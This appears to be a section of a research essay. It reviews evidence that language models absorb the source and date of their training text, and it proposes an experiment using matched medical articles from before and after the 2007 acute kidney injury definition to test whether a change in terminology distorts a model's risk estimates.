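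### From encoded sources to wrong answers

These experiments show that language models encode the source and date of text, and that both can influence their output. But there is only indirect evidence that a change in writing practice gives models false beliefs about the world.

In the closest result, from Waight and colleagues (cited by Li and colleagues), further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. But those articles contain arguments for the government's position, so a model could learn their claims without identifying their source. Li and colleagues themselves tested retrieval, in which a model is given documents before answering. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o, state-media articles about disputed territories. The models' agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of 16 settings and rose in two. This shows how supplied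 documents affect a model's answers, but not what the model retains from training.

The answers naming outdated office-holders are more clearly wrong, but they were wrong because the world had changed and the models' answers still reflected the old text. A test of institutional practice needs a case where people changed what they wrote about something that stayed the same.

### A test with matched documents

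The 2007 definition of acute kidney injury could be such a case, since it counted smaller rises in creatinine than the earlier standard. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital meet the old definition and 30 of them die. The new definition adds 100 patients with milder injury, five of whom die. The reported death rate falls from 30% to 17.5%, although no patient's risk has changed.

Researchers could collect medical articles that use each definition and match them by journal, topic, length and article type. Sorting them by the definition they cite would be safer than sorting by date alone, because doctors adopt new definitions gradually. Articles from those years also predate chatbots, so machine-written text would not complicate the comparison.

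The researchers would then train one copy of a small model on the earlier articles and another on the later ones, and ask each how likely a hospital patient is to die after their creatinine doubles. A doubling counts as kidney injury under either definition, so the new definition should not change the answer. If the second copy gives a lower risk, the new definition may have distorted its answer.

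Treatment may also have improved between the two sets of articles. To help control for this, the researchers could include a disease whose definition stayed the same and subtract any change in the model's answers about it. They would also need a fact that did change, to check that the training was strong enough to alter an answer. *Rewriting History* (2025), which describes how to add or remove training documents and measure the effect, found that adding relevant documents does not guarantee that a model learns a fact.

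The copies could still differ simply because the articles quote different death rates. To test whether a model uses the period as a cue, the researchers could train a third copy on both sets and put a short passage before the question, with the terminology and layout of one period but no figures. If the answer changed with the passage, the model would be treating the style of the text as information about the patient.

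A fourth copy could be trained on the same articles, with the date and definition stated at the top of each. If its answers stayed the same whichever passage came first, that would support the case for giving models more information about their sources. A university group should be able to afford the experiment, since Mukherjee and colleagues trained 23 one-billion-parameter models from scratch.
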